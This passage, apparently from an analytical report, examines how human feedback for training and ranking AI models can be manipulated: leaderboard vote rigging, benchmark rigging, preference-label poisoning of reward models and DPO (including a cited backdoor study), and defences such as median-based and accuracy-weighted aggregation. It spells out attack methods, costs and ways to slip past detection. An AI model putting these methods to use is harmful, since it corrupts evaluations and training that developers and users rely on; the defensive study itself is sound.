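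The weights in the hardness proofs are much larger. To prove that veto with four candidates requires many NP queries, Hemaspaandra and colleagues turn logical formulas into weights whose number of digits grows with the formula. A formula with 20 variables and 80 clauses produces weights of more than 70 digits. No developer would count one rater's label that many times more than another's.

If a developer calculates weights from raters' past accuracy, the weights might have fifteen decimal places, which would make the list of exact totals too long. But the group could round the weights to two decimal places. With twenty members, rounding would change any total by at most 0.1, so it could matter only if the result was almost exactly tied.

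### Good odds instead of a guarantee

The sequential theorems show that it is hard to decide whether a guarantee exists. This doesn't imply that it is hard to find a ballot with good odds, because a fast method for finding such ballots would not generally give a fast way to decide whether a guarantee exists.

Suppose a program finds a ballot for the sixty-first rater after which A wins in 9,990 of 10,000 simulated votes. The painkiller group would be happy with that ballot, but it still wouldn't know whether any ballot guarantees that A wins. Even if A had won all 10,000, some rare set of later votes might still defeat it, and one such set is enough to rule out a guarantee.

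The hardness carries over if the group needs to know its best possible odds exactly. If every set of later votes has some chance of occurring, the group can guarantee a win if and only if its best odds are 100%. A program that always calculated those odds exactly would therefore also solve the hard problem of deciding whether the group can guarantee a win. But a manipulator seldom needs an exact figure. For any given plan, 10,000 simulations will usually estimate the chance of success to within about one percentage point, if the assumptions about outsiders are right. The theorems about guarantees don't establish that even a nearly best plan is hard to find, though that may be true under some artificial rules.

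A group that only wants to raise A's score has an even easier task, because it can report A as better in every comparison that includes A. In the hardness proofs, a near miss counts as a complete failure, so a coalition that has to split its weight 12–12 gains nothing from a 13–11 split. A group that wants the finished model to recommend A more often would lose very little from such a miss.

Exaggerating a mild preference, which Wojtowicz and colleagues showed can pay when labels are noisy, takes no searching either.

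### A stream of labels is not one election

Hemaspaandra and colleagues assume a single election with a known rule and a fixed list of voters, even when the voting order is unknown. Feedback systems often differ on all three points.

A public arena has no last voter, and if any number of outsiders may still vote, they can overturn any lead in total wins. The theorems show that it is hard to determine whether a coalition can guarantee its result, but in this case the answer is always "no". The coalition can still try to put A ahead on the day the developer collects the data, but it has to guess how many votes will arrive by then.

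Retraining lets manipulators experiment. In an election, a coalition learns whether its plan worked only when it is too late to change it. If a developer updates the model every week, the painkiller group can try one pattern of labels, ask the new model about headaches, and try another pattern the following week. The group can then observe the effect of its labels instead of predicting it, although a small effect might be hard to distinguish from the effect of everyone else's labels. The updated model may also write different responses, so a plan based on last week's A, B and C might be useless.

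If the developer fitted scores to each prompt separately, each prompt would be a small election among four responses, which would be easy to manipulate. But a real reward model shares its parameters across prompts, so a label on an answer about headaches can change the score of an answer about back pain. Choosing the best set of labels across thousands of prompts might well be a hard problem, but it isn't the one the voting theorems address, and its difficulty would depend on the model and the training method.

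One general result carries over. Suppose training always produces the same model from the same labels and uses polynomial memory, and suppose the group can quickly check whether the finished model does what the group wants. Then, with a fixed list of raters, deciding whether the group can guarantee success is in PSPACE, by the same argument as for elections. This is only an upper bound on the difficulty, so it doesn't show that manipulation is hard.

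A lack of information is a separate obstacle from computational hardness, as it is in elections. A rater may not know how the developer filters labels, what other data goes into training or how heavily training penalizes straying from the reference model, so she can't work out the effect of her label, however powerful her computer. If the developer published everything, including the code and all the other labels, a rater who had only lacked information could run the training herself and see what her labels do. But if choosing her labels was computationally hard, it would still be hard, because she would have too many sets of labels to try and no quick way to find the right one.

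Expense is also different from computational hardness. Each trial run might cost a lot of money, but a group that needs only ten runs isn't facing a problem that grows exponentially. The group could also test its labels on a smaller model first, though the results might not transfer.

### Juries that rank responses

The hardness results would be more likely to carry over if training included an actual election. Conitzer and colleagues propose such a method, called reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. A jury replaces the single rater for each prompt. Each juror ranks the responses, an explicit voting rule combines their rankings into one, and the developer trains the reward model on the combined ranking. The voters, the rule and the options would all be known, and every ballot would be a full ranking. If jurors voted in turn and saw earlier ballots, the sequential theorems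 would apply to each prompt's election too.

However, if votes have equal weight, the election is hard to manipulate only if there are many responses. Ranked pairs is NP-hard for a single manipulator to manipulate, but with four responses, a juror who votes last has only 24 ballots to try. With ten responses she has about 3.6 million, which a computer could still search. Twenty responses would make this search impractical, but each juror would have to read all twenty and, in the worst case, make at least 62 comparisons to rank them.

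Conitzer and colleagues also describe a system that could handle longer lists because nobody would have to read every response. Each time a user enters a prompt, the system would generate many responses, predict how a representative group of people would rate each one, and hold a simulated vote. Since the ballots would be simulated, a manipulator would have to influence the model that predicts them, through the feedback used to train it. The voting theorems don't cover this kind of manipulation.

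A developer could instead keep separate labels and change the rule that combines them. Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether an option can still win under ranked pairs is NP-complete even when the data consist of pairwise totals. Döring and Peters prove that finding the fewest results to reverse to make a losing option win is NP-complete under Split Cycle. Both problems are hard even without full rankings, but only in the worst case and when there are many options.

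### The cost of a rule that is hard to count

The developer has to compute the result of its chosen voting rule. This is quick for ranked pairs and Split Cycle, although under ranked pairs, deciding whether a particular option could win under some way of breaking ties can be NP-complete. Finding the winner under Stable Voting is PSPACE-complete, and this difficulty doesn't come from manipulation or from voters taking turns.

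The hardness comes from how the rule defines a winner. You remove each option in turn and use the same rule to find who would win among the rest. Of these winners, the one with the largest head-to-head margin over the option removed wins the whole election. (Stable Voting considers only winners that are undefeated under Split Cycle, while a simpler version considers them all.) To prove that finding the winner is PSPACE-complete, Dickey and colleagues represent each variable in a logical formula with two options, one for "true" and one for "false", so that removing one of them amounts to choosing a value.

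The straightforward method checks every subset of the options. Four options have 16 subsets, twenty have about a million, and thirty have about a billion. A website that runs a few polls a day can manage this for moderately long lists, but a developer would have to repeat it for every prompt.

The results can also be hard to justify. In a fifteen-candidate example from Dickey and colleagues, one candidate beats ten of its fourteen opponents but loses the election. The winner under the simpler version beats only one opponent. A developer might hesitate to train a model towards a response that raters liked less than nearly all the others.

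In return, the developer gets little protection, because a list long enough to make the votes too hard for a manipulator to count may make them too hard for the developer to count too. With some lists of medium length, the developer may be able to count the votes once while a manipulator can't count them for every possible ballot. Even then, the difficulty of counting doesn't rule out a shortcut for finding a useful lie.

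Designers can face hard problems even when they don't choose a hard rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Ahmadi and colleagues on content moderation, where users adapt to whatever policy a platform adopts. Finding the policy that best balances free speech against the distortion caused by this behaviour is NP-hard, so the platform faces the hard problem, rather than the users trying to get round its rules.

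## What have tests of manipulated votes and labels found?

The test closest to the painkiller group's situation uses votes from LMArena, a public arena where people vote one at a time and can see the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues took about 100,000 stored votes on 55 AI models and added up to 10,000 votes meant to raise one target model's ranking. They repeated this with each model as the target. The simulated attacker was given random pairs of models, most of which didn't include the target, and picked a winner from each.

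The attacker had two ways to choose her votes. With the greedy method, she calculates the Bradley–Terry scores that would follow from each possible vote and casts the one that helps the target more. With the simpler rule, she calculates nothing and votes for the target when it appears, and otherwise for the answer she thinks is worse. Those other votes hurt strong models, which are often ahead of the target, just as the painkiller group hurt B by reporting C over B. The tactic works here for the same reason, since Bradley–Terry rankings tend to follow Borda counts.

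| | Greedy method | Cheap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise | 20 places | 15 places |
| Models that rose more than ten places | 23 of 55 | 21 of 55 |
| Models that moved into the top five | 8 | 15 |
| Calculation | New scores for every vote | None |

Neither method searches through the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to cast 10,000 votes. The greedy method accounts only for the effect of the next vote, which may be why the rule that takes little computation got more models into the top five.

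Small rises were easier. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 added votes, or 2% of the total. The best predictor of how far a model could rise was the number of rivals less than 50 points above it. (On the arena's scale, a 50-point lead gives a model about a 57% chance of winning a comparison.)

The number of manipulated votes an attack requires grows in proportion to the total number of votes in the arena. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of the dataset from a quarter of the original to double, the same share of manipulated votes produced about the same rise. LMArena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so manipulating 2% of them would take over 100,000 votes.

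Researchers have simulated the attack only on stored votes, and the main results assume that the attacker can tell which models she is looking at. In a separate test, simple methods identified most of the open-weight models with over 80% precision, but proprietary models with only 40% to 50%, compared with 25% from guessing. To use the rule that takes little computation, the attacker has to recognise only the target model.

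An attacker may be able to raise a model's rank without casting false votes. Fleisig and colleagues also added battles in whichever language favored the target model most, without changing who won them. Adding Hungarian battles moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. A strategyproof rule wouldn't stop this, because every vote can be sincere. Computational hardness wouldn't stop it either, because the attacker has only about 40 languages to compare.

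As a defence, Fleisig and colleagues propose a version of Bradley–Terry based on the harmonic Borda count, which gives 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. In the three-rater headache election, the false ballot A, C, D, B made A win by 7 points to 6 under the ordinary Borda count. With harmonic points, B would still win by 2.25 to 2, because B loses only a quarter of a point when it moves from second place to last. Nauru uses this rule in its elections, and research they cite suggests that strategic voting is much less effective there than in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections.

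They tested the defence against a different attack, in which someone enters copies of other models to improve the target's position, and the results were mixed. At their preferred setting, the largest possible rise fell from 15 places to 8, but the average rise went up slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. At full strength, the average rise was 4.39 places. They haven't tested the defence against false votes.

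### When other people keep voting

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, ran a larger simulation with about 1.7 million votes on 129 models from the same site, then under an earlier name. An attacker with 20,000 votes raised her target model by about 4 places on average when she voted only on comparisons that included it, and by about 10 when she voted on every comparison. The paper also reports that hundreds of votes can be enough for a smaller rise.

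The attacker didn't need the full voting record. In one version she had it and recalculated every score. In another she saw only the published scores and estimated the effect of each vote with a short formula:

new score = old score + μ × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the model's chance of winning, and μ sets the step size. She did only about one place worse with this shortcut.

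Min and colleagues then added up to 100,000 votes from other users, which the attacker couldn't see when she chose her own. She still gained 10 places when she had the full record of earlier votes, and 8 when she had only the published scores.

Of these tests, this one comes closest to online manipulation, and not knowing the other votes made little difference. The outsiders were ordinary users with no interest in stopping the target, unlike the hostile outsiders in Hemaspaandra and colleagues' model.

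Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes. The manipulator had to recognise the models from their answers, she didn't know how often the site would show each one, and other people were voting too. Her target model rose by about 5 places when she had the full record and 3 when she had only the published scores.

Zhao, Rush and Goyal found in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that poor votes from outsiders can make an open leaderboard's rankings unreliable even when they are only 10% of the total, whether the voters are malicious or just don't care.

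### What an attack costs

Huang and colleagues counted the prompts an attacker submits as well as the votes she casts. She has to submit a prompt each time to find out whether her target has come up, and she votes only when she thinks she has recognised it.

| Target's move | Votes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5th place to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th place to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

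One attacker submits more than 50 prompts for every vote because the site picks models nearly at random. The attacker in Min and colleagues' study avoids most of these extra prompts by voting on every pair.

Huang and colleagues estimate the total cost as

(accounts × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of learning to recognise the target.

With no defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the total is about $440, nearly all of it for learning to recognise the target. Defences raise the other two terms. If the site allowed each account 100 prompts, the climb from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts. If it ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare for each new one, at about $2.20 a prompt, and the same climb would cost around $450,000. (This would not work against a model that is easy to recognise on any prompt, for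 example because its owner has hidden a watermark in its answers.)

The cost formula has no term for working out how to vote. Once the attacker recognises her target, she votes for it.

An attacker also has to avoid detection. Huang and colleagues tested a statistical check that flags users whose votes differ too much from the usual pattern. It caught an attacker who voted at random whenever her target was absent, but not one who voted in line with the public ranking instead. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking made the second attacker detectable, but it also misled honest visitors.

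Min and colleagues found that the same check worked against their attacker when she had the full voting record. But when she mixed in some ordinary votes, the check mostly failed, and she kept over 85% of her gain. The version of the attack that used only the published scores was hard to detect even without ordinary votes mixed in. Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradicted a strong favourite. The strictest filter they tested cut the gain from about 10 places to 6 or 7.

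In January 2025, the arena's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

### NP-hard to rig, and solved anyway

Developers can also rig a ranking by training a model on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats each task in a benchmark as a voter who ranks the models. Training on a task then amounts to bribing that voter to put the developer's model first. The problem is to find the fewest tasks the developer must train on to top the leaderboard.

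The paper answers this question for two benchmarks, MMLU (22 models, 57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 reasoning tasks). The table shows the median number of tasks a model needs.

| How the benchmark combines results | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | Finding the fewest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of scores | 16 | 13 | Easy |
| Median score | 23 | 12 | Easy |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | NP-hard |
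| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | NP-hard |

Under the arithmetic mean, the developer starts with the task on which the model could still improve most and works down from there. Mean win rate, the share of models that a model matches or beats on a task, averaged over all tasks, gives the same ranking as the Borda count if there are no ties. Under this rule, the developer has to catch every rival with the same set of tasks, and a task that helps against one rival may not help against another. That makes the problem NP-hard, but standard optimisation software solved it exactly for both benchmarks. With 24 tasks there are fewer than 17 million possible sets, so even trying them all is feasible.

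Mean win rate resists rigging better than the other rules. To rig it, the developer has to train on 78% of MMLU's subjects and 92% of BIG-Bench Hard's tasks. NP-hardness doesn't explain this resistance, because pairwise majority, where a model must match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks, is also NP-hard to rig, yet rigging it on BIG-Bench Hard requires training on one fewer task than rigging the arithmetic mean. These figures assume that training on a task gives the model a perfect score there and leaves its other scores unchanged, which makes rigging look easier than it would be.

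### From rankings to training labels

Arenas rank models and don't train them, so none of these results shows that false votes changed a model's behaviour. The votes could still end up as training data. Arena shares some feedback with developers, and anyone can download the votes that Fleisig and colleagues used. None of the arena studies establishes whether a developer has trained a model on such votes.

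Other researchers have altered training labels directly. In an early study, *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) let an attacker flip a limited number of preference labels to raise the scores of responses the attacker had picked. The limit represents how many fake accounts the attacker can open or raters they can afford to pay.

In one test, Wu and colleagues used a dataset of 30,000 pairs of answers, labelled by which answer was less harmful, and a reward model built from LLaMA-7B, a small language model from 2023. When they flipped 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The flips also had a significant effect on models trained with that reward model, and the defences they tried made almost no difference. They ran this experiment only once because it required so much computing. In their other tests,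 on simulated robots, video games and product recommendations, the attacker often needed to flip between 1% and 10% of the labels.

The number of ways to choose 90 labels out of 30,000 has 265 digits. Wu and colleagues compared an elaborate optimisation method with a simple one that flips the labels on responses most similar to the target. The better method varied between tests, but the simple one was often about as good and sometimes much better.

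DPO, which skips the reward model, is vulnerable too. *SAFER* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which adding 0.5% poisoned preference data was enough to plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

Later work has looked for the smallest set of label flips an attack needs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method that starts from one set of malicious labels and can find another that produces the same reward model with fewer flips.

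### When choosing the labels is hard

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) proved in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that it can be NP-hard for an attacker to make DPO training produce a particular set of weights. They study a simplified model that rates each response by a weighted sum of fixed features.

Their proof starts from the effect of a single flip. Suppose the model currently gives A a 73% chance of beating B. A label for A pushes the model towards A with a strength of 0.27, and a label for B pushes it the other way with a strength of 0.73. Flipping the label therefore changes the push by 1. If the model gave A a 60% chance, the strengths would be 0.40 and 0.60, and the change would again be 1. So the attacker can calculate the effect of each flip before training starts. It is

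v = β × (features of the preferred response − features of the other response),

where β is the DPO setting that usually equals 0.1.

At the weights the attacker wants, the honest labels still push the model away, so she has to choose labels to flip whose combined effect exactly cancels that push. This is almost the Partition problem when there is a single feature, and when there are many, the same flips have to cancel the push on all of them at once.

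Flips that only bring the trained weights close to the ones an attacker wants are still useful to her. Yang and colleagues prove that if a push of size ε is left over, the trained weights will be within ε/m of her target, where m measures how strongly training pulls the weights towards their best-fitting values. They also give a greedy method that provably finds the right flips if few are needed and their effects don't overlap too much. In tests on the Stanford dataset of Reddit votes, the method did much better when the effects overlapped less.

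So computation can hinder an attacker who wants one particular model and has to choose among labels with similar effects. But the painkiller group only wants a higher score for A, and any label flipped from a rival to A helps.

Even an attacker with unlimited computing power needs a minimum number of flips. Each flip changes the push by at most 2β, so with β at 0.1, cancelling a push of size 20 takes at least 100 flips. If the attacker adds new labels instead of flipping old ones, the number needed grows in proportion to the dataset, according to a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that Yang and colleagues cite. Fleisig and colleagues found much the same for arena votes.

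In the label-flipping studies, the attacker chooses which existing labels to flip. A contractor who passes labels on to a developer could do that, but the sixty-first of 200 raters can't change what the first sixty reported or wait to see what the last 139 will report. Attacks are also possible while labels are still coming in, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites 2025 work on them.

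## What protects sequential feedback, and at what cost?

A developer can make some lies pointless by changing how it combines raters' reports. In the earlier example with true ratings of 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, the first rater could lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median is 6 whatever she reports. If the true ratings were 3, 6 and 8, she could change the median only by reporting more than 6, which would move the median further from her true rating.

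The median is strategyproof, as Conitzer and colleagues put it, if a rater's only goal is to bring it closer to her true rating. But a rater who wants one response to beat another can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose the developer collects separate ratings for A and B and picks the one with the higher median. Two raters give A a 6 and a 9, and both give B an 8. The third belongs to the painkiller group and thinks A deserves 7 and B deserves 5. If she rates both honestly, B wins with a median of 8 to A's 7. If she gives A a 10 instead, A's median rises to 9 and A wins.

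Where the condition holds, the median also resists manipulation by coalitions, a result that *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) credits to Moulin (1980). If raters below the median misreport, they can only push it up, and raters above it can only push it down. A coalition with members on both sides could move it either way, but the members on one side would always lose.

A rater can still manipulate the median with fake accounts. If the rater whose honest rating is 3 opens two more accounts, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls from 6 to 3.

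### What a strategyproof method can cost

Preference labels are harder to protect than single ratings. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that two existing RLHF methods for raters who disagree are not strategyproof. In their model, each response has features and each rater gives each feature a weight.

Suppose one rater cares only about how strongly a response promotes the painkiller, and another cares only about the response's safety advice. The developer estimates both raters' weights from their labels and picks the response with the higher total value.

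| Response | Promotion | Safety advice | Total, honest labels | Total, false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ¾ | 0 | ¾ | ¾ |
| B | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |

The first rater's false labels imply that she dislikes safety advice as much as she likes promotion. A then wins, and she gets ¾ instead of ½.

In the worst case, one such rater can eliminate almost all the value the raters would otherwise get. Suppose B is worth a total of 0.99 to ten raters, while A is worth 0.1 to an eleventh and nothing to anyone else. A also mentions a cartoon mascot, which nobody cares about. The eleventh rater labels as if the mascot mattered enormously to her, which makes A appear to be worth 0.995. A wins, and the true total falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that A's true value can be as close to zero as you like. Their example requires that one rater can claim a preference as strong as all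 the others' combined.

A strategyproof method would prevent this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method sometimes achieves only about 1/k of the best possible total. Their proof turns an election into a training problem with one prompt. Each response has a feature of its own, so raters can value the responses in any way. Each rater values her favourite at 1, her second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then act as a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must do one of two things:

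- It always picks one particular rater's favourite. Suppose she ranks A first and B second, and the other 199 raters rank B first and A last. The method picks A, which is worth 1 in total, although B is worth nearly 200.
- It never picks anything outside a fixed pair of responses. If all 200 raters rank those two third and fourth, the winner is worth almost nothing to anyone.

Adding randomness doesn't help. Suppose 200 raters each value a different response at 1, the same second choice at just under 1, and everything else at about 0. If the developer picks a rater at random and follows her preference, the total value to all raters is about 1, while the shared second choice would give them nearly 200. With enough responses, a lottery over fixed pairs would rarely pick the shared choice either.

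Real preferences may be much easier to handle. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that picking a rater at random for each query lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit on four real datasets, one of them about chatbot responses.

### A median of raters' weights

To avoid the worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use a median:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's labels, using the Bradley–Terry model.
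2. Around each rater's estimate, mark out the range of weights that her labels make plausible.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Since each rater's weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Train the model that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

The method assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently. The best model then maximizes each feature with a positive median weight and minimizes each feature with a negative one. A rater who likes safety advice can only hurt herself by reporting a negative weight for it, and exaggerating her positive weight has no effect. If raters could report their weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof.

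With labels, the developer has to estimate the weights, and errors can flip the sign of a median. A rater can therefore gain a little by lying, but with probability at least 1 − δ her gain is no more than

C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

Here n is the number of labels she gives, d is the number of features, and C is a constant. The number κ is larger when the developer learns less from her comparisons about the full range of things the model might do. The developer needs four times as many labels from her to halve the limit. Six labels from each rater, as in the headache example, would guarantee very little, but a contract rater may supply thousands.

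Protection also reduces performance. Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound on this loss has two terms. The first shrinks as the number of raters, k, grows. The second is proportional to k/√n, where n is the number of labels from each rater, so doubling the number of raters requires four times as many labels from each to keep it constant.

The first part depends on the median approaching the average as raters join, which happens if their weights are spread symmetrically but not if the weights are lopsided. Suppose 60 of 100 raters give safety advice a weight of −1 because they find it slightly tedious, and 40 give it +4 because they need it. The average is +1 but the median is −1, so the model leaves the advice out, and it would do the same with 10,000 raters split the same way.

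The assumption that features are independent is also strong. A developer choosing between the two responses in the first example can't combine A's promotion with B's safety advice, and a chatbot with limited space may have to cut some promotion to fit in more safety advice, or the reverse.

The guarantee holds whatever the other raters report, so seeing earlier labels doesn't weaken it. But it requires the other raters' labels to be fixed, so an early rater may still gain by misleading later raters who can see running totals and react to them.

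### Coalitions that trade votes

Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee covers one dishonest rater at a time. Coalitions of raters can manipulate a median taken separately for each feature, as *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* also notes. Suppose three raters have the following weights, and the model sets each feature to +1 or −1 to match the sign of its median weight.

| Rater | Weights on the three features | Benefit if all are honest | Benefit if 1 and 2 trade |
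|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, −1, −1 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | −1, 3, −1 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | −1, −1, 3 | −1 | −5 |

With honest reports, all three medians are negative. Raters 1 and 2 then agree that each will report a positive weight on the other's favourite feature. Both gain, and rater 3 loses. The deal is fragile because rater 1 would get 5 if she broke her promise and rater 2 kept his.

The members of the painkiller group all want the same thing, so they have nothing to trade. On each feature, their honest reports already push the median in the direction they want. The group could still gain from estimation errors, and from any features that the model can't separate.

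A developer could instead try to train a voting rule to withstand coalitions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes work by Li, Shah and Giusti, who train a neural network to combine votes while a simulated attacker changes some of them. The paper lists training against realistic coalitions, with limits on their size and information, as an open problem.

### Weights that follow accuracy

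Feedback that arrives over time gives a developer another option, which is to trust raters according to their record. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, designed a mechanism for feedback collected in rounds, for example once a week. For each pair of responses, a rater reports how likely it is that the first will turn out better, as a number from 0 to 1. The developer takes a weighted average of the reports and trains the model on it. Later it learns which response really was better, and multiplies each rater's weight by

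1 − α × (report − result)².

The result is 1 if the first response was better and 0 if not, and α controls how fast weights change. If a round has several prompts, the developer averages the squared errors.

A rater who wants as much weight as possible does best to report what she believes. If she believes the chance is q and reports r, her expected squared error is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

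Only the first term depends on her report, and it is zero when r = q. For example, a rater who believes the chance is 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24 if she reports 0.6 and 0.40 if she reports 1.

Other ways of rewarding accuracy can encourage lying. In Hao and Duan's example, a system sets a rater's weight to 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the result, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The same rater would expect a weight of 0.3 if she reported honestly and 0.6 if she reported 0.8 or more.

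The measure of the mechanism's performance is regret, which is its total squared error minus that of the most accurate rater. Suppose one rater is always right and another is always wrong. A plain average is always 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 per round, or 25 after 100 rounds. Under the new mechanism, with one prompt per round, the wrong rater's weight shrinks by about 8% each round, and the total squared error is about 2.5.

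The regret of plain averaging can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T, while the new mechanism's regret with N raters is at most 3√(T ln N / 2). The proof uses the sum of all the raters' weights, which can't fall below the weight of the most accurate rater, and that weight shrinks slowly. When the weighted average is badly wrong, raters with a lot of weight must have been wrong too, so the sum drops sharply. This can't happen very often, or the sum would fall below the most accurate rater's weight.

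The bound takes a long time to become useful. A system that ignored its raters and always reported 0.5 would have a squared error of 0.25 per prompt. With 200 raters, the bound guarantees a lower error only after about 380 rounds, or more than seven years of weekly updates. The mechanism may do much better in practice. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) reports experiments with real datasets in which the most accurate rater's chance of being chosen started equal to every other rater's and rose to over 0.9.

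### When there is no right answer to wait for

Hao and Duan's mechanism requires a way to check later who was right. Their 2026 paper covers questions such as whether a road was congested, which sensors in the road surface can settle afterwards. They acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check, and no sensor can establish which headache response people like best.

Their 2024 paper uses customers' later experience as the right answer. That could work for the headache example, but it changes the raters' job from stating their own preferences to predicting other people's. A rater who reported unusual tastes would lose influence. The painkiller group could also pose as customers and corrupt the answer that the developer uses to judge raters.

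If no correct answer becomes available later, a developer might judge raters by how well they agree with one another. Hao and Duan prove that under a common method of this kind, honest reporting isn't always a rater's best strategy, because a rater can appear reliable by copying the majority.

The proof of honesty also assumes that raters want weight for its own sake. The painkiller group wants A to win, so its members could build up weight with honest reports and use it on prompts about headaches. Suppose a round has 50 prompts and only one is about headaches. A member thinks A has a 40% chance of turning out better but reports 100%. With 200 raters and a year of weekly rounds, α would be about 0.30, so she would lose only about 0.2% of her weight by lying. Twenty members could do this together, and in the last round lying would have no downside for them.

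A liar could also regain her influence by opening a new account if newcomers started with a weight of 1, as the original raters do. Weights can only fall, and a rater who is right 80% of the time, and always reports 0.8 for the response she favours, would have a weight of about 0.08 after a year. The developer can start newcomers lower, as Hao and Duan do when they analyse late arrivals, but then accurate newcomers have to wait to gain influence. A newcomer who started with a tenth of an established rater's weight, and whose expected squared error was 0.1 lower than that rater's, might not catch up within a year.

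### Hiding the totals

A developer can also keep the voting rule and limit what raters know or how many accounts they control. None of the measures in the table makes a manipulator's computation harder.

| Measure | What it does to a manipulator | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding totals until collection ends | Removes information | Outsiders can't check the count as it happens |
| Random order and assignment | Removes information and control over which labels to give | Raters can't choose subjects they know well |
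| One account per person | Limits the size of a coalition | Raters lose anonymity, and some can't or won't prove who they are |
| A rule that resists extra accounts | Removes the incentive to open them | The rule can't take account of how many people agree |
| Detecting coordinated labels | Adds a risk of being caught | Honest raters with unusual views may look suspicious |

The best evidence for hiding totals is theoretical. A cautious lone voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no safe lie under Borda, as Conitzer, Walsh and Xia proved. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, study coalitions that know the rule and their own members' preferences but not how outsiders will vote. They call a group's lie obvious if it meets either of these conditions:

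- Honest voting could lead to a result that every member likes less than anything the lie could lead to.
- The lie could lead to a result that every member likes more than anything honest voting could lead to.

Under a rule that always elects an option if more than half the voters rank it first, a coalition of less than half the voters has no obvious lie, because the outsiders could still elect any option whatever the coalition did. Larger coalitions can have one. Suppose the rule is plurality and 101 of 200 raters like C least. C could win if they split their honest votes between A and B, but not if they all vote for A.

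The Borda count isn't generally a rule of this kind, but the same reasoning applies to the painkiller group. If all 180 outsiders rank the same response first and divide the lower places evenly, that response gets at least 540 points, and no other response can get more than 240, even with the group's help. So any response can still win, whatever the group reports, and the group therefore has no obvious lie.

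Even when the best lie isn't obvious, the group can still choose one that is likely to work. If it suspects that B is popular, ranking B last will probably help A. To gauge B's popularity, the group could ask a few dozen outsiders for their opinions, or question the current model if the developer retrains it every week. A developer would have to hide both the votes and the scores, since Min and colleagues' attacker needed little more than the scores.

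Hiding totals also prevents early votes from swaying honest raters. The developer can publish the labels once collection ends, which restores some openness but lets manipulators see where the next round starts. A public arena can't hide its totals for long without giving up its live leaderboard.

### Random order and assignment

A random voting order can take away a coalition's guarantee of success, as in the ten-rater election, even though it can make the computation easier. The coalition can still favour A whenever possible.

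Random assignment limits where a coalition can concentrate its labels. Suppose a developer needs one label on each of 30,000 comparisons, 30 of them about headaches, and 200 raters label 150 each. If raters can choose their comparisons, the painkiller group can take all 30. If the developer assigns them at random, the group's twenty members will receive an average of three. Twenty raters with random assignments would also receive, on average, only nine of the about 90 labels that Wu and colleagues' attacker chose to flip.

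Random pairing makes no use of raters' expertise. A pharmacist is probably a better judge of headache advice than most raters, but would see no more of it than anyone else. Random pairing also works less well in an arena, where users can keep asking for new pairs or vote on every pair, as Min and colleagues' attacker does.

### Counting people instead of accounts

Identity checks stop one person from posing as twenty, but they don't stop twenty people from colluding or a briber from paying real raters as they log in. The evidence for these checks is mostly that they raise an attacker's costs. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, the attacker in Huang and colleagues' study would have to recruit 2,060 people instead of opening 2,060 accounts.

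A rule that resists multiple accounts would make such checks unnecessary. Conitzer and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from taking part under more than one name. Majority voting isn't false-name-proof, because a rater who prefers A can outvote two who prefer B by opening two more accounts.

One false-name-proof rule for two responses is to pick A if every vote is for A, pick B if every vote is for B, and otherwise toss a coin. If a rater opens extra accounts, using them to vote for the response she prefers never changes the result, and using them to vote against it can only turn a unanimous win for that response into a coin toss. Coalitions of real people also gain nothing by lying. But if 199 raters prefer B and one prefers A, the developer has to toss a coin.

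### Looking for coordinated labels

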